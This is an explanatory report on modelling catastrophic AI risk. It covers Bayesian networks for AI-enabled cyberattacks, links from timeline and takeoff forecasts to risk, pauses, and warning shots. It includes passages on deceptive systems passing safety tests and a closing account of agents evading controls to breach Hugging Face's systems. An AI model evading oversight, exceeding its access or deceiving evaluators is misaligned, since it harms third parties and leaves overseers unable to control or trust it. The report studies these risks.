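The group linked these quantities to AI systems' scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. For more scenarios, the group used language models as simulated experts, and one human expert checked all their estimates for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then turned the estimates into a distribution of damage for each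 scenario. The group found that AI increased the risk across attack types, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them attack more often.

The second method starts from a risk threshold. AI companies have published thresholds beyond which a system needs stronger safeguards, but many depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) proposed using Bayesian networks to calculate the probability that a threshold has been crossed. Their sample threshold concerns AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope. They broke it down into types of attack and illustrated the method with phishing, in which criminals trick people with deceptive messages.

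One node in their phishing network is the increase in attack volume due to AI, which has four possible levels. Its parents could include the availability of AI tools for attackers and the effectiveness of phishing filters. Other nodes cover how convincing the messages are and how well countermeasures work. The final node would give probabilities for risk levels such as low, medium, high and intolerable. The numbers would come from tests of AI systems, incident records, research and expert opinion.

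To combine expert estimates with data, they suggest treating each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For instance, an estimate of 30% with a weight of ten counts as three successes in ten attempts. If researchers then observe 20 successes in 40 attempts, the combined estimate is 23 in 50, or 46%. The numbers in this example and the next are invented.

| Convincing AI tools widely available? | Filters keep pace? | Chance of this combination | Chance that losses become intolerable |
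|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.01 |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.05 |

The total risk is 8.6%. Suppose a regulator has set a limit of 10%, and a new test shows that the tools are widely available. The first probability becomes 1 and the risk rises to 11.2%, over the limit. Better filters, with a 0.8 chance of keeping pace instead of 0.6, would cut the risk to 6.6%. The 10% limit can't be derived from the network, and Jackson and colleagues regard choosing it as a question for society rather than statistics.

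The two methods overlap, since the scenario-based one also contains a Bayesian network, but they have different uses. Breaking an attack into steps helps a defender find the step where a precaution would help most. A threshold network can include many causes and defences at once, but it needs many more probabilities that nobody has measured.

### What the workshop left open

The 22 experts at the workshop did not settle which kind of diagram suits which risk. Most current models describe a single attack against a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Modellers could add those reactions, but each one adds uncertain numbers, and participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data. They also noted that methods built on selected scenarios probably give a lower bound on risk, because they omit attacks that nobody chose to model.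 Such a bound can help to compare precautions but can't show that a system is safe.

Another open question was who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Forecasters with good records might be used instead, but nobody knows how well they would do on technical questions. Human experts also have biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that they may overestimate a risk because of a recent, well-publicised failure. Language models cost less than experts, but they can be biased towards well-documented situations, and different models can give inconsistent estimates. Using them to estimate the risks of language models is also circular, and a sufficiently capable system might skew its answers.

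Incident databases seldom show whether attackers used AI. Better records would be of limited help, because as more attackers use AI, it will get harder to estimate what attacks would be like without it. Participants mostly agreed that modellers should update a network after a major event, such as the release of a much more capable system. They did not agree on how often to update it, or on what standard of proof to apply to a model of something that has never happened.

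### Testing a network before its final event

Many of a network's nodes describe ordinary events, so modellers can still test its forecasts without a catastrophe. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. A network that gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and one that gave 30% scores 0.49. A modeller would need dozens of such events to tell skill from luck.

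Experiments can test other parts of the network. Some developers give novices a hacking challenge with and without AI help, and a modeller can compare the results with the network's estimate for that step. This is a valid test only if the results have not already gone into the network. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing whether a network would have predicted known attacks from earlier data. One candidate is a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. New attacks make better tests, because a modeller who already knows about an attack may have built the network to fit it.

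Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers most need checking. In Pilditch's network, the final risk is proportional to the chance that the surrounding systems are vulnerable, so raising that chance from 20% to 50% raises the risk from 1.6% to 3.9%. Raising the chance that deployers misunderstand those systems from 40% to 50% increases the risk only to about 1.7%. Research on the first number would therefore be much more valuable, though sensitivity analysis can't show whether either number is right.

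To test the arrows in a network, modellers can build several networks with different arrows and compare their predictions. Suppose two networks start with equal weight. The first gives a 12% risk of catastrophe and a 60% chance of some earlier event, and the second gives 2% and 20% (all figures are invented). If the earlier event happens, Bayes' rule raises the first network's weight to 75%, and the weighted risk rises from 7% to 9.5%. Weather forecasters and climate scientists combine models in a similar way. But if the networks give the same probabilities to every earlier event and differ only in the probability table for the catastrophe, only the catastrophe itself could provide evidence for one over the other.

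### From misuse to alignment

Most of this work on current risks concerns people misusing AI, especially for computer crime and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues include only parts of the risk of losing control of AI, and note that this risk has no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step by step how six catastrophic risks could unfold, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but doesn't aim to give probabilities.

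Alignment is harder to put into a network than an ability such as hacking, partly because a test would have to show what a system will do when it has the chance, not just what it can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of systems are misaligned and that 95% of aligned systems pass a safety test. If only 20% of misaligned systems pass, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 30% to 8%. If misaligned systems know how to deceive the testers and 90% of them pass, a pass lowers it only to 29%. In general, the value of a safety test depends on how deceptive the system is, which is part of what the test was meant to find out.

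A scenario writer can still borrow from the misuse models. A misaligned AI system trying to break into a company's computers has to complete many of the same steps as an equally skilled human hacker, so estimates of success at each step may be a reasonable starting point. But the models' figures for the number of attackers and how often they try come from records of past attacks by human criminals. For AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, those figures depend on how many systems are misaligned and what goals they have, which the misuse models don't estimate.

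## Feeding timeline forecasts into a risk network

Growth models produce dates and takeoff speeds. A risk network needs both, but the networks described so far mostly do without them. Carlsmith's chain contains one date, the 2070 deadline, and Pilditch raised his starting probabilities linearly from year to year. A modeller can pass a growth model's results to the network as a single probability, a distribution of dates, or complete simulated histories.

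### From one probability to whole runs

The simplest way to feed a timeline forecast into a risk network is to enter one number, the probability that advanced AI arrives by a certain date. In Carlsmith's chain, it would replace the 65% for premise 1. If a growth model gave 90%, his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.1%. A single probability doesn't distinguish an arrival in 2028 from one in 2069, although researchers would have four more decades to work on alignment in the second case.

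A modeller can keep more of the forecast by giving the network an arrival-date node with several bins, each with its own chance of catastrophe. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| 2040 to 2069 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Later or never | 0% | 20% | 10% |
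| **Total risk** | | **12.1%** | **16.6%** |

The new forecast raises the chance of arrival before 2070 from 80% to 90%. A modeller who fed only that number into the risk network would raise the risk in proportion, to 13.6%, and would miss the effect of the shift towards dates before 2030.

The bins still leave out takeoff speed, because each bin's chance of catastrophe is an average over fast and slow takeoffs. To include it, the modeller can feed the growth model's Monte Carlo runs into the network one at a time. Each run has an arrival date, a takeoff speed and, if the model includes rival developers, the leader's share of the world's compute. The modeller sets the matching nodes to these values, calculates the chance of catastrophe, and averages the results over all the runs to get the total risk. Because each run's values stay together, the total reflects any correlation between them,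 such as early arrival with fast takeoff.

This requires the individual runs. Epoch AI's website for Davidson's simulation summarises 10,000 draws, but a summary that lists dates and speeds separately can't show which date went with which speed. Some models don't cover takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a group that measures what AI systems can do, covers only the time until AI can do AI research. The leader's share is harder to obtain because neither GATE nor Davidson's model includes competing developers, so a modeller would have to add a rule for it.

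The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an example of working with whole runs in August 2026. Its model simulates when AI will become an Automated Coder, meaning that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates how long AI takes to match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. One of the group's forecasters thought the model was too confident about the dates. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, while he preferred 60% and 80%. He kept the simulated runs but changed how much each one counted. On average, a run with an Automated Coder before 2030 would count as 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86 of a run, and a run without one by January 2035 would count nearly double. He also capped some very long takeoffs and lengthened some very short ones, but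 otherwise each run kept its own takeoff speed.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff together

This example, also with invented numbers, shows how much it can matter which arrival dates go with which takeoff speeds. Arrival is equally likely to be early or late, and takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. The last three columns give the probability of each combination under different assumptions about how the two are related.

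| Combination | Chance of catastrophe | Early tends to be fast | Unrelated | Early tends to be slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Early and slow | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Late and fast | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Late and slow | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Total risk** | | **21.2%** | **18.0%** | **14.8%** |

Where early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff, the probability of fast takeoff is 0.7 if arrival is early and 0.3 if it is late. Where early arrival tends to come with slow takeoff, those values are swapped. In every column, the overall probabilities of early arrival and fast takeoff are both 0.5. A modeller who entered only those overall probabilities into a network, with no arrow between the nodes, would get 18.0% whichever column was correct.

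The size of the gap depends on how the two dangers combine. Moving one percentage point of probability out of each mixed combination, one to "early and fast" and the other to "late and slow", raises the total risk by 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.32 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe for "early and fast" were 0.18 instead of 0.50, that sum would be zero and the total would be 10% in all three columns. The pairing therefore matters when a fast takeoff adds more danger to an early arrival than to a late one. This seems likely, because researchers will have done less alignment work before an early arrival, and a fast takeoff leaves them little time to catch up.

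### Which way the relationship runs

Published models mostly pair early arrival with fast takeoff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, measures how quickly AI research would speed itself up if the only thing improving were AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run. In 17% of all simulations, and 35% of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027, each doubling of research speed would take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Some of the model's inputs strengthen the effects of automation both before and after superhuman coding. The modellers also assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve at related rates, so they built in part of the relationship.

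Davidson's simulation also pairs early arrival with fast takeoff, unless every run uses the same training requirement. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year if his median for the training requirement is 10^36 FLOP, and about 40% if the median is about 10^31, which would bring advanced AI much sooner. When he held the requirement fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delayed its end by three. Early arrival therefore goes with fast takeoff if the modeller is unsure how much compute advanced AI needs, but with slow takeoff if the modeller is unsure only how much easier the earlier systems are to build.

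Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to build the AI Futures Project's model, doubted its answer. He thought that if advanced AI arrived late, takeoff might be extremely fast, since developers would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently. Cotra suggested the opposite on the blog Planned Obsolescence, writing that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for AI that fully automates science. Both judgements concern mechanisms that nobody has observed, so a scenario writer can reasonably start with the early-and-fast pairing but should also run the network with the opposite one.

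### Dates for different things

Forecasters also use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean different systems. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. They will then seem to expect a long takeoff, because they measure it from an earlier milestone. In pooled forecasts, early AGI dates would therefore correlate with slow takeoffs even if every forecaster expected the same events in the same years.

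The dates themselves can be misleading for the same reason. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts for transformative AI that range from 2027 to 2047. The 2047 date comes from a survey that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the same survey gave 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. The two dates are 69 years apart, but a careless reader could enter either one for the same variable in a risk network.

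| Term | What AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | All of a leading company's coding |
| APS system (Carlsmith) | Beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans and understand its situation |
| AGI (Davidson) | All cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, after less than a year of adaptation |
| Transformative AI (Growiec and Prettner) | Every economically valuable task, better than humans and without help |

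If a modeller replaces Carlsmith's premise 1 with a forecast of transformative AI as Growiec and Prettner define it, even an accurate forecast may make the risk look too distant. An APS system needs to excel only at some tasks, so it could arrive years before a machine that can do all of them. A forecast of the Automated Coder could place the risk too early or too late. It would be too early if a system that writes excellent code lacked the planning ability or the understanding of its situation that Carlsmith requires, and too late if an APS system appeared first in some other field.

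A node for the delay between the two kinds of system can correct this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an Automated Coder is 50% by 2033 and 60% by 2035. An APS system follows immediately with probability 0.3, two years later with probability 0.4, and ten years later with probability 0.3. The chance of an APS system by 2035 is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.4 × 50%, or 38%. The ten-year delay adds nothing, because an Automated Coder would have had to exist by 2025. Without the delay node, the network would use 60%. This correction covers only the case where the Automated Coder comes first.

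Takeoff speed needs the same care. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, and that by "fast" he meant minutes to days. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the world economy. For cognitive tasks in AI research, he gave about 30%, because he expected AI to reach the first 20% of those tasks earlier, which would make the takeoff longer. A node labelled "takeoff under three years" therefore needs to specify which tasks it covers.

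### What a pause does to a forecast

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This suits a network with a separate node for government restrictions, which would count the same slowdown twice if the forecasts already allowed for it. But the forecast dates apply only to the branch of the network in which nobody intervenes.

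In the other branch, simply adding the length of the pause to every date gives the wrong forecast. A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating its developers' engineering work to surpassing human scientists in every field. A lab's installed compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research. A lab that halves the share of its compute devoted to research therefore finishes in 22.1 months rather than 36.

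By the same equations, a lab that stopped capability research for the first 12 months would have four times as much compute when it resumed. If it then used the same share as before, research would go twice as fast at each level of capability. Takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18, so it would end five months late. A network that moved the end date by a year and kept the old takeoff speed would overestimate the delay and underestimate the speed.

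In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan points out that a lab starting a year late after a pause could follow its original path exactly, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. A pause could therefore lead to a faster takeoff or a better-protected one, depending on what developers do afterwards. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements and assumed the growth in compute, so these figures describe a scenario, not a measured effect.

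Another difficulty is that observing a late arrival and causing one can imply different risks, as the invented example above shows. In the column where early arrival tends to bring fast takeoff, an observer who learns only that arrival was late should put the risk of catastrophe at 4.4%. Suppose instead that a treaty turns every early arrival into a late one without affecting takeoff speed. Seven in ten of those delayed takeoffs are still fast, so their risk is 7.6%. Averaging them with the arrivals that would have been late anyway gives a risk of 6.0%. The risk would be higher still if the delay also made takeoffs faster.

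It is better to rerun the growth model with the policy included. The AI Futures Project has changed its model to simulate the leading system's training run explicitly, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A policy's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, extra investment makes takeoff significantly faster if spending would not otherwise have reached its maximum by the time takeoff starts, but does not change the maximum speed if spending would have reached its maximum by then anyway.

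### Whether later arrival is safer

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asked when superintelligent AI should arrive to minimise the total risk of an existential catastrophe. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing one. He thought the chance might have been 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. For comparison, he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe this century, which already allows for serious efforts to prevent one. He guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point.

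These two guesses amount to a probability table for an arrival-date node, with a risk of 42% for arrival in 2030, 32% in 2040 and 12% in 2060. McAleese chose a straight line because he expected several influences to roughly cancel out. Easy discoveries would run out, but there would be more researchers, and their experiments would become more relevant as the systems they studied came to resemble the final one.

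If risk falls in a straight line as arrival gets later, a modeller needs only the average arrival date. An even chance of arrival in 2030 or 2060 then carries a 27% risk, the same as certain arrival in 2045. If risk falls along a curve, the spread of dates also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that risk starts at 50% in 2022 and halves every ten years. Certain arrival in 2045 then carries a risk of about 10%, but an even chance of 2030 or 2060 carries about 16%, because arrival in 2030 is much riskier. McAleese lists diminishing returns, which would produce a curve, as a possibility, so a network should use the full distribution of arrival dates.

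Delay also exposes people to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. McAleese used Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate while the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which come with a particular event. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, and the arrival of a new technology is a step risk. He calculated from Ord's estimates that state risks add up to about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the one percentage point of risk that a year of alignment research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, he argued, people could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without much added risk.

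Step risks from other new technologies are much larger. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, most of them unforeseen, combine to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that superintelligence should perhaps come sooner if these risks are higher than the risk from AI or are rising. But the century totals are a poor guide to that choice, because 8% spread evenly over the century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while each year of delay would still reduce AI risk by one point.

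The comparison changes if another danger arrives all at once. Suppose engineered pandemics become possible in 2040 and bring their whole risk, 1 in 30, in that year (the date is invented). On McAleese's line, superintelligence in 2039 carries a 33% risk. Waiting until 2041 lowers the AI risk to 31%, but people must first survive 2040, so the total risk is 1 − 0.967 × 0.69, which is also about 33%. The two extra years of alignment research don't lower the total. A network for comparing superintelligence dates therefore also needs the dates of other dangers.

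McAleese's method doesn't distinguish between ways of delaying AI. He warned that if chips keep improving while superintelligence is delayed, more groups will be able to afford to build it, including some with no safety staff. Delaying chip production would avoid this problem, unlike delaying AI research alone, so the two kinds of delay could need different probability tables even if superintelligence arrives on the same date.

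### When danger changes the date

The network so far only lets the arrival date affect the risk. But a frightening accident might lead governments to restrict AI or investors to withdraw, which would delay its arrival. To include this feedback, the modeller gives each year its own copy of the network and draws an arrow from accidents in one year to investment in the next. If the rules stay the same from year to year, every copy can use the same probability tables.

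In an invented example, investment is either high or low. Each year, advanced AI arrives with probability 0.2 if investment is high and 0.05 if it is low. If a year of high investment ends without advanced AI, there is a 0.3 probability that a serious accident has happened, after which investment stays low. The table compares this example with a forecast in which investment always stays high.

| Year | Arrival if investment stays high | Arrival if accidents cut investment |
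|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| **Within five years** | **67.2%** | **50.3%** |

The yearly copies also record what happened before each arrival. About one in seven of the arrivals in the last column comes after an accident has cut investment, and a modeller could give these a lower chance of catastrophe, since developers would be working under closer scrutiny. Pilditch's network doesn't record this history. Each extra piece of history, such as the number of past accidents, needs another node in every year, and with many such nodes it is easier to simulate thousands of histories than to calculate exact probabilities.

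Gan's paper on risk ceilings models a similar loop with equations. The danger in any month rises with AI's capability and with how fast that capability is increasing, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe at roughly 1%. When the danger reaches the cap, the lab slows down and moves compute into safety research. Without safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumed, that would take all of the lab's compute for about 17 months.

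The arrival date then depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If a rival country would catch up after a year's delay, the lab has 18 + 12 = 30 months, and it can keep to both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed. A growth model that left out danger would give 18 months in every case.

### Risk inside a growth model

Growiec and Prettner, who first circulated their work in 2025, put the probability of human survival directly into an economic model. They begin with four questions, each with a probability that assumes the events before it have happened. Transformative AI arrives within some chosen period (p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), and its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃). If its goals are good at first, they may still go wrong later, because the AI can't or won't correct them (p₄). The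 probability of extinction or permanent loss of power is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner chose several illustrative sets of values to match well-known AI figures' overall risk estimates. Two of these sets give almost the same risk but describe very different futures.

| Outcome | All four at 50% | p₁ = 100%, p₂ = 30%, p₃ = 30%, p₄ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI, and growth much as today | 50% | 0% |
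| Transformative AI, with people still in charge and somewhat faster growth | 25% | 70% |
| AI takes over, its goals stay good, and growth explodes | 6.25% | 10.5% |
| Catastrophe | 18.75% | 19.5% |

This model makes the strong assumption that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In GATE, by contrast, the economy grows by more than 30% a year while a planner representing human households still decides how to divide output. A scenario writer who thinks people could keep control of a very fast-growing economy would need to change these four branches before using them.

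After a takeover, the model counts human welfare as the value of consumption in each year, discounted for the future and multiplied by the chance that humanity has survived until then. In one version, side effects of growth, such as pollution or people's loss of purpose, create a yearly risk of extinction. This risk equals a constant times the logarithm of consumption, so it increases as the economy grows. Suppose the constant is 0.01 (an invented value) and consumption starts at its minimum level, where the risk is zero. Humanity then survives for 25 years on average if consumption grows by 25% a year, and for 56 years if it grows by 5%. An AI that could revise its goals would notice the danger and spend more on safety, but one with fixed goals would not.

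How much risk is worth taking for faster growth depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A rough calculation with the model's formulas compares a world without a takeover, growing at the 1.75% a year that Growiec and Prettner use, with a gamble between immediate extinction and 25% annual growth forever. It assumes, purely for illustration, that consumption starts at ten times the minimum and that the planner discounts the future by 2% a year. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, the planner would accept up to a 79% chance of extinction. If its value levels off towards a ceiling, which Growiec and Prettner think is more realistic (their θ = 2), the planner would accept only about 5%. They conclude that even a small risk of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that the planner may prefer to do without transformative AI if nobody can eliminate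 the risk.

Forecast dates hardly enter any of this. A single probability, p₁, represents the arrival of AI, and time is measured from the moment of takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that short timelines leave alignment research too little time, but p₃ doesn't change with the arrival date in their model. A modeller could fix this by giving p₃ a separate value for each arrival period. For example, using invented figures, the other three probabilities could stay at 50%, with arrivals split equally between early and late, and p₃ could be 80% for early arrivals and 20% for late ones. The total risk would still be 18.75%. If a new forecast then made every arrival early, the total risk would rise to 22.5%, even though the chance that transformative AI arrives at all would still be 50%.

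## Warning shots: the July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the response

The year-by-year example assumed that investment always falls after a serious accident. Real governments and investors might ignore an accident, or respond in ways that don't make AI any safer. A first test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In December, politicians were still arguing about what to do.

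### Warning shots and fire alarms

A warning shot is an event that does some harm and so might prompt people to guard against something worse. A fire alarm, as Yudkowsky (2017) uses the term in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to react. The idea comes from research on how people behave when a room seems to be on fire. A student alone in the room responds 75% of the time, but people in groups often hold back, which Yudkowsky attributed to fear of looking foolish rather than doubt about the fire. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

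Yudkowsky argued that AGI has no such alarm, because people have not agreed on an event that would count as one. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Others had proposed chess, Go, art and driving as signals, but AI systems have succeeded at all of these without convincing most people that AGI was close. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory, by contrast, is a typical warning shot.

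Definitions of a warning shot vary. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* uses the term for any public display of misalignment that doesn't threaten humanity's existence. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development.

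The Hugging Face attack was a public display of misalignment. It was not a global catastrophe, and nobody has shown that most policymakers now want to stop AI. A risk network needs a definition of "warning shot" that covers only the event, because a definition that includes people's reaction can't be used to predict that reaction.

### From an incident to lower risk

An incident lowers the risk of catastrophe only if several other things happen. The table gives an invented probability for each one, assuming everything above it has happened.

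| Node | Question | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Can AI systems cause a serious incident? | 1 | 1 |
| Incident | Does one happen? | 1 | 1 |
| Detection | Does anybody notice? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attribution | Do investigators trace it to an AI acting against its developers' wishes? | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Agreement | Do the public and officials agree that it shows a serious danger? | 0.5 | 0.32 |
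| Response | Do governments adopt binding rules? | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Effect | Do the rules make a catastrophe less likely? | 0.6 | 0.096 |

With these numbers, about one serious incident in six leads to binding rules, and about one in ten leads to rules that help.

Capability needs a positive arrow to incident and a negative arrow to detection, because a more capable system can do more damage and is better at hiding it. Warning shots should therefore come mostly from systems that are capable enough to cause trouble but not yet capable enough to conceal it. A deceptively aligned system that waits until it can win would give no warning.

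### Fewer and later warnings

Takeoff speed determines how long developers have systems in that middle range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious incidents happen at random during takeoff, twice a year on average, and that each has the 16% chance of leading to binding rules. A four-year takeoff would have eight incidents on average and a 72% chance that at least one leads to binding rules. A six-month takeoff would have one incident on average, a 15% chance of binding rules, and a 37% chance of no incident.

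Warnings also come proportionally later in a fast takeoff. The first incident arrives after six months on average, which is an eighth of the way through a four-year takeoff and the very end of a six-month one. If governments need 18 months to write a rule and bring it into force, only incidents in the first two and a half years of the slow takeoff can lead to a rule before the takeoff ends. The chance of a useful rule is 55% in the slow case and zero in the fast one.

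This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of a slow takeoff, because it treats each incident as a fresh chance for governments to act. A government that ignored three incidents is likely to ignore a fourth. A fast takeoff could also cause more incidents per month, because it could put many more agents to work. Neither correction changes the result much if the whole takeoff is shorter than the time it takes to pass a law.

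### How a warning can fail or backfire

A commenter under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quoted an objection to relying on warning shots, that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that is easy to patch, and the second person has a reasonable case because nothing terrible happened. The objection goes back to the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023.

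Strong evidence may also move sceptics only a little. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% may still not want to stop AI development.

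*Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the different argument that institutions are not prepared to use a warning. Engineers can examine a failed bridge, but developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can work out in detail what went wrong inside one. A united international coalition might still learn from a near escape, but no such coalition exists. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* concludes more hopefully that if few people are planning for ambiguous warnings, a little planning could make a large difference.

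A response can also raise the risk. Developers who train a system until it stops misbehaving visibly may only teach it to hide its misbehavior. A country that restrains its own laboratories may lose its lead to one that takes less care. A pause can make the eventual takeoff faster, as in Gan's model. Companies may report fewer incidents if each report leads to a lawsuit. These possibilities are a reason to keep "response" and "effect on risk" as separate nodes.

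### What happened in July

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading public models. Several hundred agents took part.

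Before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

OpenAI learned that it was responsible partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it found out when it asked for credentials to be cancelled and heard that they already had been. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and later asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, which ran to 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*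 (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier signs. The analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can study a failed AI, because investigators can study what the agents did and wrote, even if they can't fully explain why.

People agreed on what happened in the attack much sooner than on what it meant. The agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking test, and OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August OpenAI called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that put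 growth before safety. He also called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

People who see the attack as a security fault will want stronger barriers around tests, those who see misalignment will want changes to training or a halt, and those who see a careless company will want lawsuits and fines. An "agreement" node with only the values yes and no would miss these differences, because most people could agree that the attack was serious and still want different remedies.

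It is also unclear whether the attack served as a fire alarm. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Without a comparable figure from before July, the poll can't show whether the attack changed many minds.

### The response up to December 2026

Companies acted first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations in separate tests, wrote on 31 August that it had suspended some of its own riskier training and outside cyber evaluations. In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security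 concerns*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The September pause was a response to a second incident, so it is weaker evidence of how companies respond to a single one.

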